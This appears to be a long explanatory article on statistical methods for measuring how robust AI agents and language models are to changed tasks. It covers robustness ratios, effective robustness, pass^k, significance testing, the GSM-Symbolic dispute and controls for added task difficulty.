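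The ratio is unreliable when success rates are low. An agent that goes from two successes in 100 to one has a ratio of 0.5, although a single lucky run could explain the change. If the agent never succeeded on the original tasks, the ratio is undefined. The odds ratio fails at both 0% and 100%. In games, even random actions earn some points, so a tester should subtract a random player's score from the agent's scores before calculating a ratio.

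Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio that cannot exceed 1:

robustness = min(q / p, 1).

The cap keeps every result between 0 and 1, so the score can be averaged with other measures of reliability. It also biases the score downward, because chance can lower the capped score but can't raise it above 1. Suppose an agent isn't sensitive at all, but chance makes its measured ratio 1.1 in one test and 0.9 in another. Without the cap, the average is 1. With it, the results are 1 and 0.9, and their average of 0.95 looks like a small loss of robustness.

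This bias grows with the variation in the measured ratios. If they follow a bell curve centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the capped ratios average about 0.96. Testing more tasks reduces the variation and therefore the bias. Averaging the capped results of many small tests does not reduce the bias, because each result has the same downward bias. A tester can avoid the problem by averaging the ratios before capping.

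The cap also hides improvements. An agent that performs 20% better with a new data format would get the same score of 1 as an agent whose performance didn't change. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored near 1 when faced with tool faults or changed data formats, so these measures barely distinguished the models. The tests used a fault probability of 0.2 and medium-intensity format changes, and the researchers note that agents in real use face a wider range of disruptions.

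### Comparing an agent with others that had the same original score

Using the difference, the ratio or the odds ratio means assuming how success on the variants should depend on success on the originals. Researchers in image recognition have instead tried estimating this relationship from data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) starts with two classifiers. One drops from 80% to 75% when tested on new images, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new images but has dropped much further, so accuracy on those images alone doesn't show which is more robust.

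Their solution is effective robustness, which asks whether a model does better on the new images than its original accuracy predicts. First, they test many ordinary models on both sets of images. They then fit a curve β(p) that gives the expected accuracy on the new images for each original accuracy p. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = q − β(p).

Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the originals typically reach 70% on the new images, and those with 90% reach 82%. The first classifier scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +5 points. The second scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −6 points.

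Taori and colleagues found the curve by converting both accuracies to log odds and fitting a straight line through 78 standard models. If the slope of such a line is exactly 1, every model on it has the same odds ratio. With any other slope, the expected odds ratio changes with capability, so effective robustness can correct for patterns that a fixed formula would miss.

On one set of new photographs, collected to reproduce the original test set, the line fitted the standard models almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to improve robustness barely lifted models above it. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which gained only about 1 to 2 points. One model trained on 300 million extra images fell slightly below the line.

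A technique can have a positive ρ and still make a model less accurate on the new images. Training on deliberately distorted images gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with video frames, because they did better than other models of similarly low accuracy. But their accuracy on the difficult frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same type of model without the training. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the new images with the technique minus the accuracy without it. They recommend looking for a technique that improves both effective and relative robustness.

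Later research supported the approach in many cases but also found exceptions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between original and shifted accuracy in tasks that included satellite images, wildlife photographs and estimating an object's position. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that it can also be negative. In one experiment, models learned to classify handwritten digits from data with misleading colours and wrong labels. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on the original data also did better on the new data, but when many were wrong, the models that did better on the original data did worse on the new data.

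For agents, the line for one kind of change may not hold for another. Fitting a new line takes results from many agents with a wide range of scores, and a study with ten models gives a much less certain line than one with 78. Effective robustness also compares agents only with one another. If a new date format halves every agent's success rate, they all have an effective robustness of zero, even though each completes only half as many tasks as before.

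### Tasks that break and tasks that start working

All the numbers so far are calculated from two overall success rates, so they can miss changes on individual tasks that cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 original tasks. After a change, it fails 10 of those 80 but completes 10 of the 20 it had failed. Its success rate is still 80%, so the difference is zero and the ratio is 1, even though the outcome changed on 20 tasks.

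In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) therefore counted problems that "broke" separately from those that were "fixed". He tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on pairs of school maths problems that had the same structure but different names and numbers. The model attempted 1,000 pairs in each of three ways: reasoning in words, writing a single program, or writing and running code one step at a time.

| Method | Drop in accuracy | Broke | Fixed | Total changed |
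|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 1.3 points | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Code in steps | 1.4 points | 25 | 11 | 36 |
| A single program | 1.7 points | 31 | 14 | 45 |

The first two methods have almost the same drop in accuracy, but the second has over 50% more changed outcomes. As Kutakh points out, a method that breaks many problems and fixes many others can have the same net drop as a stable one. The differences between the three methods were not statistically significant, so the table is better evidence for counting both broken and fixed problems than for preferring one method.

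Flip counts also include flips from run-to-run variation, which occur even when the task doesn't change. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and attempts each unchanged task twice, it will succeed and then fail on about 16% of tasks, and fail and then succeed on another 16%. About a third of the tasks flip, even though the net drop is zero. Before attributing flips to a modification, a tester should count how many occur when the agent attempts the original tasks twice.

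### Best, worst and every time

When each task has several variants, a tester can also take the agent's lowest success rate among each task's variants and average these rates over all tasks. Taori and colleagues used a similar measure for video, taking the worst result among the frames close to a given one. People found these frames nearly identical, but classifiers often gave different answers for them.

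Measuring this number requires running every variant repeatedly. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of ten variants, so it isn't sensitive to the changes. If the tester runs each variant once and counts the task as a success only if all ten runs succeed, the expected score is about 35%, and with 20 variants it would be about 12%. The true success rate on the worst variant is still 90%. Even with repeated runs, trying more variants makes it more likely that one will look bad by chance, so worst-case scores from studies with different numbers of variants can't be compared directly.

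The measures pass@k and pass^k have the same dependence on the number of attempts, but they state it openly. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, Kelly and colleagues estimate them as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the agent succeeds in 5 of 6 runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of them. Every choice includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only 5 of the 15 choices avoid the failed run, so pass^4 is 1/3.

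A single failure has such a large effect because the formula uses only six runs. An agent whose true chance of success is 5/6 would succeed four times in a row about 48% of the time. The estimates are correct on average over many sets of six runs, but they can be far off on a single task.

For a family of tasks, Kelly and colleagues combine the results of all its variants, including the original:

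family pass@k = 1 − (1 − pass@k₁) × (1 − pass@k₂) × …

family pass^k = pass^k₁ × pass^k₂ × …

Each subscript refers to one member of the family. With four members and k equal to 4, family pass@4 estimates the chance that at least one of 16 runs succeeds, and family pass^4 estimates the chance that all 16 succeed. If the agent succeeds in 5 of 6 runs on every member, family pass@4 is 1 but family pass^4 is 1/81, or about 1%. Requiring every run to succeed quickly magnifies small differences. Two models that were 6.6 points apart on a single try were 29.4 points apart on family pass^4.

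Family pass^4 combines sensitivity with run-to-run variation. Suppose agent E has a 95% chance of success on every member of a family of four, while agent F always succeeds on three members but has only an 80% chance on the fourth. Both average 95%. Only F is sensitive to the changes, yet their chances of succeeding in all 16 runs, four on each member, are almost the same, at 44% for E and 41% for F. To distinguish them, a tester has to report the success rate on each member separately.

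### How performance changes as the edits get stronger

A single drop also depends on how strongly the tester changed the tasks. One solution is to apply a change at several levels and plot the success rate at each, which gives a degradation curve. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) did this with 100 school maths problems and four older language models. It used seven kinds of change at five levels each, including paraphrases, misspellings, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions, for a total of 4,473 variants.

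For most kinds of change, the level depends on the share of characters that differ from the original text. This share is easy to calculate, but it is a weak indicator of how difficult the variant is. For conflicting instructions, the levels range from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator.

Golsefid summarises the curve with two numbers, stability and the collapse point. Stability is the share of correct answers, weighted by how much of each problem's text was changed. If a model solves a problem with 10% of its text changed but fails one with 40% changed, its accuracy is 50% and its stability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. The collapse point is the first level of editing at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems.

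Unlike stability, the collapse point adjusts for a model's original score, so it can separate sensitivity from capability. On formatting changes, the small model phi4-mini had a stability of 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.95. This gap reflects a difference in capability, because the models' accuracies on the original problems were 0.72 and 0.94, and formatting hardly affected either of them. Measured by collapse point, GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, while the other three models never collapsed on them.

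The combined curve for all kinds of change falls steeply at the fifth level. The accuracy of o4-mini, the strongest of the four models, drops from 98% on the original problems to 65% at that level. Golsefid attributes the steep fall mainly to questions based on an impossible premise. The right response to these is to point out the problem instead of giving a number, which o4-mini rarely did. It never reached its collapse point on paraphrases, misspellings, formatting or irrelevant text. The combined curve therefore mixes meaning-preserving changes with a meaning-changing one, so a curve for each kind of change is much more informative.

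Two agents can have the same collapse point and the same average score but decline differently. Suppose both score 90% on the originals. At the five levels, the first scores 86%, 82%, 78%, 74% and 70%, while the second scores 90% at each of the first four and 30% at the last. Both average 78% and collapse at level five. Users might notice a problem early with the first agent because it gets gradually worse, but they would have no warning before the second fails.

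### Extra work for the same result

An agent can succeed just as often on modified tasks but need more steps, time or money, as some coding agents did on rewritten programs. *AgentPerturb* measured the use of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average on modified tasks, but median token use hardly changed.

A few very long runs can produce this pattern. If ten runs each use 10,000 tokens and one rises to 83,000, the average goes up by 73% while the median stays the same. A company paying the total bill should look at the average, while a customer who wants to know how long a typical request takes should look at the median.

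Counting only successful runs can also be misleading, since an agent that gives up early on every difficult variant would seem to use few tokens. *AgentPerturb* therefore divides the number of successes by the tokens used in all runs, including failures. By this measure, Hunyuan-3-High achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens. Token use also varies between identical runs. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that might use 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next for the same request. Testers need to run the original task repeatedly to know whether an increase in token use is unusual.

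An agent's progress through a task is a less reliable sign that it is coping. Lyu and colleagues turned 620 science problems into sequences of 3 to 13 steps and introduced difficulties along the way, such as conflicting evidence or misleading suggestions. Agents often kept moving through the steps after their information or reasoning had gone wrong. A test that recorded only how many steps they finished would have missed these errors.

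### Choosing a number for a decision

The right number depends on how the result will be used. If a government wants to know whether an agent can break into a computer network, the agent's best performance matters most. An agent that fails with one wording may succeed with another, and an attacker can keep trying, so a low average would be poor evidence that the agent lacks the ability. The tester should therefore use several wordings and scaffolds, allow many attempts, and report pass@k or the success rate on the best variant.

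The task must be one that luck alone can't solve. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Lucky guesses are much less likely to break into a well-protected network, so even one success is informative if the tester confirms that it was genuine.

An airline that wants to predict how often the agent will succeed in ordinary use should give common requests more weight in the average. It can estimate the weights from its own records. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of requests in ordinary wording and 60% of those in unusual wording. If 70% of passengers use ordinary wording, the expected success rate is 81%. A simple average gives 75%, which would be right only if both kinds of request were equally common. The weighted average is close to what Jo and Wilson mean by capability.

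The average success rate is not enough when nobody checks an agent's actions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can still help someone who checks its work, but they consider it unacceptable for use on its own. For unsupervised use, an airline should look at the success rate on the worst variant and at pass^k.

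A worst-case score covers only the tested variants, so the airline should treat it as an upper limit on the agent's performance in the worst real case. The airline should also find out how serious the failures are. An agent that stops and asks for help when it can't read a date has failed the task, but it does far less harm than one that books the wrong day.

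## How can a real drop be told from chance or from a harder task?

An agent's score can fall on modified tasks even if the agent isn't sensitive to the modification. The drop may be due to chance, or the modified tasks may be harder for anyone. A tester has to account for both possibilities before attributing the drop to sensitivity.

### One run of each version

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, give an example from a coding benchmark. An agent built on the model Kimi K2 received a bug report about a Morse code table in which the entry for the digit 1 was missing its dot, and corrected the table. In another run, the same report began with "How are you doing today?", and the agent failed.

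The greeting may not have caused the failure. If the agent fixes this bug in half of its runs, whatever the report's first line, it will succeed on the original and fail on the variant in a quarter of all such pairs of runs. Three runs of each version are still too few. Even if the agent succeeds all three times on the original and never on the variant, randomly assigning three successes and three failures to the two versions would produce a split this clean, in either direction, 10% of the time. With four runs of each, the figure is about 3%. Real results are rarely so clean, so a claim about a single task usually needs many more runs.

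*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't eliminate variation between runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer. They removed the randomness and also made the model's calculations independent of whatever else the server was processing. One agent, UI-TARS-1.5, still completed an average of 29.0% of tasks per run but only 20.5% in all three runs. The two figures would have been equal if the runs had been identical.

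### The same tasks in both conditions

Testers usually care about the average drop over many tasks, which they can estimate with fewer runs of each task. The best design is paired, meaning the agent attempts the same tasks in their original and modified forms. If the original and modified versions came from different sets of tasks, one set might happen to be easier. Pairing removes this source of error by comparing each task with itself.

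Each task should also have several variants, since a single paraphrase may contain one unlucky word. The tester then calculates a drop for each task,

dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the agent's success rate on the original of task i and qᵢ is its success rate on that task's variants. The estimated drop is the average of dᵢ. If there are M tasks and the standard deviation of dᵢ is s, the standard error is s / √M, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average.

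M is the number of tasks, however many runs each one had. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks, with 50 runs on each original and 50 on its variants. It always succeeds on the originals, but on the variants it always succeeds for 18 tasks and always fails for the other two. The average drop is 10 points. Treating the 1,000 variant runs as independent gives an interval of about 8 to 12 points. But the variant runs for any one task all had the same result, so the tester has observed only two sensitive tasks out of 20. Treating tasks as the sampled units gives an interval from about −4 to 24 points, because another 20 tasks of the same kind could easily include no sensitive tasks, or five. The wider interval is unnecessary only if the agent will never have to do any other tasks.

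The bootstrap method gives such intervals without a formula. The tester draws 20 tasks at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keeps all of each task's runs, and recalculates the average drop. The tester repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With so few tasks, the interval can be too narrow.

This also affects how to spend a limited number of runs. If each task gets K pairs of runs, the variance of the average drop is

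τ² / M + ω² / (MK),

where τ² measures how much the true drop differs between tasks and ω² is the random variation in a single pair of runs. More runs per task reduce only the second term. Suppose τ is 20 points, ω is 50 points and the budget is 900 pairs. Thirty tasks with 30 pairs each give a standard error of 4.0 points, while 300 tasks with three pairs each give 2.0. Raj and colleagues suggest using about as many tasks as variants per task, but this default assumes that all tasks have the same underlying consistency. They acknowledge that the best split is different when they don't. In the rewritten-code experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop, so testers of coding agents would do well to favour more tasks.

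### McNemar's test

When each task has one result per condition, testers can use McNemar's test (1947). Suppose an agent gets these results on 100 tasks.

| | Variant solved | Variant failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original solved** | 70 | 10 |
| **Original failed** | 6 | 14 |

The success rate falls from 80% to 76%. The test ignores the 84 tasks with the same outcome in both conditions, because they give no evidence of whether the change did more harm than good. Of the other 16, 10 broke and 6 were fixed. If the change made no difference overall, each of these 16 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 10 or more breaking would be 22.7%. A 10 to 6 split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this chance to get a p-value of about 0.45. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so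 chance could easily produce this drop. To reach significance, at least 13 of the 16 changed outcomes would have to be breaks.

The test doesn't show that the agent is robust either. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about −4 to 12 points, so a drop of 10 points is still plausible. Without pairing, the standard error would be about 5.9 points instead of 4.0, and the interval would be wider.

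For agents A and B from the airline example, the overall scores are enough to tell whether the drop could be due to chance. Agent A's score fell from 80 to 79, so it newly failed one more booking than it newly completed. That gives a p-value of 1, however many results changed. Agent B's score fell from 80 to 45. Even if it completed all 20 bookings it had previously failed, it must have failed 55 that it had previously completed, and a split of 55 to 20 has a p-value below 0.001.

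### Cosmetic changes to a desktop

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used McNemar's test to study agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software such as spreadsheets, slides and web browsers. They prepared two modified desktops. One had a cursor twice the normal size, the dock of application icons at the bottom, a different icon style and the clock set to Tokyo time. The other had a small cursor, the dock on the right, another icon style, new wallpaper and the clock set to London time.

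Each agent first ran every task three times on the normal desktop. The researchers then formed a second set of three runs by combining the first of these with one run on each of the two modified desktops. For each set, they counted the tasks the agent solved in all three runs.

| Model | Average run, normal | Average run, mixed | All three runs, normal | All three runs, mixed | Net change in tasks solved every time |
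|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% | −20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% | −1 |

Only Claude's change was significant. The test statistic they used is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of tasks that became reliable and c is the number that stopped being reliable. The result is significant if it exceeds 3.84. Claude lost a net 20 tasks, so the numerator is 400, and the drop would be significant with anything up to 104 changed tasks. GPT-5's numerator is only 100, so it would need 26 or fewer. The study reports only b − c, but since GPT-5's result was not significant, more than 26 of its tasks must have changed in one direction or the other.

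Run-to-run variation helps to explain this. On the normal desktop, Claude's score was 9 points lower when it had to succeed in all three runs than in an average run, compared with 12 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi. When an agent often fails on repeats of the same task, many of its results switch between success and failure in both directions, which can hide a small effect. The researchers give a similar explanation for Kimi, which was already so unreliable on the normal desktop that changing the desktop could not make it much less reliable.

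They also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes out of three on each task, so it can detect a fall from two successes to one that McNemar's test on fully reliable tasks would miss. It ranks the changes by size and checks whether the gains or the losses rank higher. The change was again significant only for Claude.

Claude's average score across runs fell by 2.7 points and GPT-5's by 1.5, but the study didn't test whether these drops differ, so the results don't show that Claude is more sensitive than GPT-5. Even if the true effects are equal, one drop can be statistically significant while the other isn't.

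Reusing a normal run probably made the drops look smaller. Only two of the three runs in the mixed set used a modified desktop, so the average shows about two-thirds of the effect. Claude's true loss from the changes is therefore probably nearer 4 points than 2.7. The time zone is also an odd choice for a cosmetic change, because it can alter the date on the screen. The researchers say none of the changes affects whether a task is done correctly, but a task involving today's date would need checking.

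### Testing the actions as well as the result

Raj and colleagues propose two statistical tests for agents. The first measures how similar an agent's outputs are across an original task and its variants, and checks whether they are perfectly consistent. A single mismatch is enough to rule out perfect consistency, so an agent with ordinary run-to-run variation would fail even if every variant were an exact copy of the original. Failing therefore doesn't indicate that the agent is sensitive to changes in the task.

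The second test is better suited to that question because it uses repeated runs of the original as a reference. It compares the sequences of actions in the two conditions by calculating

average similarity within the original runs + average similarity within the variant runs − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

The result is zero if two runs are 70% similar on average whether both come from the original task, both come from the variant, or one comes from each. The agent varies a lot, but no more than usual when the task changes. If original and variant runs are only 50% similar to each other, while runs of the same version are still 70% similar, the result is 0.4, and the change has affected what the agent does.

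Raj and colleagues compared an agent's behaviour before and after a change to its task by measuring how similar its mix of tools was and how similar the order in which it used them was. In one modified version of SWE-bench Verified, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker instead of receiving it directly. The Kimi K2 agent's accuracy fell to about 25%. Its mix of tools stayed nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.93, but the order changed more, with a similarity of 0.55. Raj and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in sequencing. However, a change in behaviour is only a problem if the task didn't require it, and here any competent agent would have to act differently because it must look up the report first.

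On a test of function calling, the same agent's accuracy fell to 0.1% when it had to write its answer in XML instead of JSON, two common formats for structured data. Its XML had missing brackets and mismatched tags, while the same calls succeeded in JSON. No statistical test is needed to rule out chance, but the drop still has to be interpreted, because writing valid XML is a separate skill from choosing the right function.

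Some of the variants also changed the information in the task. In one, random typing errors altered the example of expected output in a bug report. A significance test can't detect such a mistake, because with enough runs a faulty variant will also produce a highly significant drop.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

A well-known dispute about maths questions involves both chance and difficulty. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the same 100-question test.

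The researchers tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the distribution of scores on the new versions. Phi-2 fell from 53% to an average of 41.4% and Gemma2-9b from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that some original questions might have been in the models' training data. They also went much further, hypothesising that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps they had seen in training.

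GSM-Symbolic reported that the drop was statistically significant for most models. Its test compared the average of the 50 new scores with the original score, which it treated as an exact value. Gemma2-27b, for example, scored 92% on the original questions and averaged 88.3% on the new versions. The 50 scores had a standard deviation of 2.56 points, so their average has a standard error of only 0.36, and the drop of 3.7 points is ten times as large. But the original test is only one version of those 100 questions. Scores on single versions typically differ from the average by 2 or 3 points, and 92% is only 1.4 standard deviations above it. About one version in seven would be at least this far from the average by chance. Phi-2's drop is 3.3 standard deviations, which is much harder to explain by chance.

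Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made a related objection in 2025, arguing that the test should allow for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded in an appendix that their results would not be significant under those assumptions, but said that extensive statistical testing would add little to their paper's main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the questions again on 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. They analysed the answers with a mixed model, a statistical method that allows for some questions being much harder than others. In their version,

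log odds of a correct answer = α + uᵢ + βV.

Here α is the average level, uᵢ is how much easier or harder template i is than average, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. β is the effect of being a variant, and e^β is the odds ratio. All versions of a template share the same uᵢ, so 50 variants of one hard question don't count as 50 separate pieces of evidence. The model is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed effect, β, with effects that vary randomly from template to template.

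The formula assumes that β is the same for every template, which is unlikely. The researchers reduced this problem by calculating their intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole templates 2,000 times. If the drop came from only a few templates, the results would vary widely between resamples, making the interval wide.

For Phi-2, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, with an odds ratio of 0.23 and an interval from 0.13 to 0.39. The odds ratio calculated from the overall success rates is 0.44. The first ratio is lower because some templates are so easy or so hard for Phi-2 that the variants hardly affect the outcome, so the odds of success on the other templates must have fallen further. For Gemma2-27b, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%. The odds ratio was 0.58, but the interval ran from 0.14 to 1.81, so the data are compatible with either a large loss or a sizeable gain.

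Only 8 of the 20 models had a significant change, far fewer than the original study implied. The other 12 may also have been affected, because each model answered only 100 original questions, once each, so moderate drops could easily go undetected. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the models' results were independent, but all the models answered the same questions. If the original questions happened to be easier than their variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants.

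### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants were harder in at least one way. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the variants were systematically larger than those in the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen numbers close to the originals, but widened the ranges slightly to get enough variants. They concluded that the range had not grown significantly overall and that the models could handle the arithmetic.

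To adjust for this, they gave each question a score for its numbers,

γ = the sum of log₁₀ n over all whole numbers n written as digits in the question.

For example, a question with the numbers 8, 40 and 500 scores 0.9 + 1.6 + 2.7 = 5.2. With γ added, the mixed model estimates the effect of being a variant among questions with similar numbers. This effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models that had shown a significant change.

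This doesn't prove that larger numbers caused the drop in all four models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers may explain a good part of the drop. For Gemma-2b, it only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, while the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08. The estimated effect was almost as large as before, but it was no longer significant at the conventional 0.05 level.

The evidence that arithmetic matters is clearer for Phi-2. When the researchers had it write a short Python program, so that the computer did the calculation, its score rose on the variants, from 63.0% to 66.6%. With a second code format, its score dropped by only 2.2 points, compared with 20.3 in the original format. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic errors shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. For two other models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, the only explanation they found was that the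 models were repeating patterns from training.

Their study is limited to 20 older models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It leaves out the four OpenAI models in the original study, and γ doesn't account for fractions, decimals or the type of calculation. The researchers also didn't re-examine an experiment in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to the questions. Those remarks had much larger effects, lowering o1-preview's score from 92.7% to 77.4%.

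The two studies also often disagree about individual models. Gemma-7b's score dropped by 24.4 points in the first and 0.3 in the second. Długosz and colleagues suggest different model versions or small differences in the prompt as possible reasons. Another possible reason is an error in the original table, which lists exactly the same average and spread on the variants for Gemma-7b and a separately tuned version of the model.

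### Testing many models at once

If a tester checks 20 models that aren't sensitive at all, using a significance threshold of 0.05, on average one of them will appear sensitive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The same problem arises when a tester tries many kinds of modification on one agent and reports the most harmful.

Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this with the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest of 20 p-values by 20, the next smallest by 19 and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. Phi-2's p-value stayed well below 0.05, but the second smallest, Phi-3.5-mini's 0.013, became about 0.25, so only Phi-2's drop was significant.

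The right count, eight models or one, depends on the question. A company that chose Mathstral before seeing any results can use its unadjusted p-value of 0.042, though this is weak evidence. Someone who searches all 20 models for sensitive ones should use the adjusted values. Neither count shows whether models in general tend to do worse on the variants, which would need an analysis of all the models together.

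### Controls for added difficulty

Once a tester has established that a drop is larger than chance would produce, four kinds of control can help show whether the variants are simply harder.

| Control | Result that points to added difficulty | Result that points to sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Match features such as length, number size and steps required | The drop disappears | The drop remains |
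| Ask people to attempt both versions | People also do worse on the variants | People do equally well on both |
| Train other agents on the variants | They also struggle with the variants | They do as well there as ordinary agents do on the originals |
| Modify held-out tasks in the same way | The drop is just as large | The drop is much smaller than on familiar tasks |

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) used the first control. They rewrote 130 high-school maths problems four times each, changing the story and the letters used for unknowns but keeping the numbers, the solution and the answer. For example, a problem about dog walkers became one about book collectors. Of 34 models, 28 scored lower on the rewritten problems. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B fell from 75.4% to 63.8%, while GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose slightly.

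Chance might explain many of these drops, although larger numbers can't. The study reports no significance tests, and GPT-5's drop amounts to about one problem in 130. The researchers also chose this kind of rewriting partly because strong models had done worst on it in a small preliminary test, so their choice may have favoured an unusually harmful change. The new story can also be longer or harder to follow, even when the numbers match.

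The original and changed instructions also need to be equally clear. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe an agent that was told to make Times New Roman the default font. It changed the default for the open document, but the checking program checked for a change to the settings for all documents. When the researchers rewrote the benchmark's instructions to state what the checker required, GPT-5's average score rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. A paraphrase that happens to remove or add such an ambiguity can therefore make a task much easier or harder. Even careful clarification introduced some errors, and people had to correct 20 instructions that had become impossible to satisfy and 5 that gave too much away.

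Testing people avoids having to list every feature that might matter, and researchers have used this control for simplified Atari games. But people and agents find different things difficult. A person would barely notice new icons but might struggle to write valid XML by hand, while a program could write the XML easily and fail because of the icons. If people score equally well on the original task and the variant, that is good evidence that the variant is no harder for someone who understands the task. A drop in human scores is harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed for a different reason.

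Training an agent on the variants tests whether systems of the same kind can learn them. If they can, the original agent's failure probably comes from what it learned and not from the difficulty of the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with an extra clause, using templates that weren't in the test. Its score on this type of question improved only slightly, which suggests that the extra clause made the questions harder for the model and not just unfamiliar. However, this result comes from a single small model, and a different training method might have worked better.

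The fourth control, which researchers have also used with coding agents, shows how much of a drop depends on familiarity with the original tasks. Suppose renaming a project's files lowers an agent's success rate by 12 points on old, public tasks but by only 5 on tasks written after the agent's training ended. The 7-point difference suggests that familiarity was helping on the old tasks, if the two sets are otherwise similar. The other 5 points could come from added difficulty or from sensitivity to the names themselves, so this control works best alongside one of the others.

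### Choosing tasks by past results

A final error is to compare results on task variants with the same runs used to select the tasks, which can show a large drop when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half of the tasks in a benchmark and a 40% chance on the other half. The tester runs each task once and keeps only those the agent solved, because a failed task can't show a drop. Two-thirds of the kept tasks are from the easier half, so the agent's true success rate on them is about 67%, but its recorded rate is 100%. If the tester then runs variants that are no harder, the agent's success rate appears to fall by about 33 percentage points.

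Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results chosen because they were unusually good tend to be worse the next time, and unusually bad ones tend to improve. If the tester had kept only the failed tasks, the agent would succeed on half of them in the next run, and a useless change to the scaffold would seem to have raised its score from 0% to 50%.

Researchers can correct for this by running the original tasks again after selection and ignoring the runs used to select them, as Mahmud and colleagues did. In the example, the new runs of the original tasks and the runs of the variants would both average 67%.

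Rerunning the originals removes the effect of lucky runs, but not of lucky wordings. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the possible wordings of each task and always fails on the other half. If the tester keeps only the tasks whose original wording worked, the agent will score 100% on every rerun of the originals and about 50% on the variants. The agent is sensitive to wording, but the drop isn't evidence that it had memorised the originals, because they were no easier than the variants before the selection. To avoid this bias, the tester can select tasks by the agent's results on one extra variant, leave that variant out of the comparison, and then run the originals and the remaining variants.

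## Why do game-playing agents fail when a game is made easier?

Rewritten maths questions and programs can be harder than the originals, so a lower score on them is difficult to interpret. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by making Atari games easier. People usually scored higher on the easier versions, but the scores of agents that had far outperformed people on the original games often fell to almost nothing.

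### Training and testing in the same game

These agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, without being given the rules of the game. The agent receives the last four screen images, in grey and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and chooses a joystick action. The game returns a new image and any points scored, which serve as the reward. At first the agent acts almost at random. Training then adjusts its neural network so that actions that led to more points become more likely. DQN, a well-known algorithm, estimates how many points will follow from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO, also common, adjusts the probability of each action directly.

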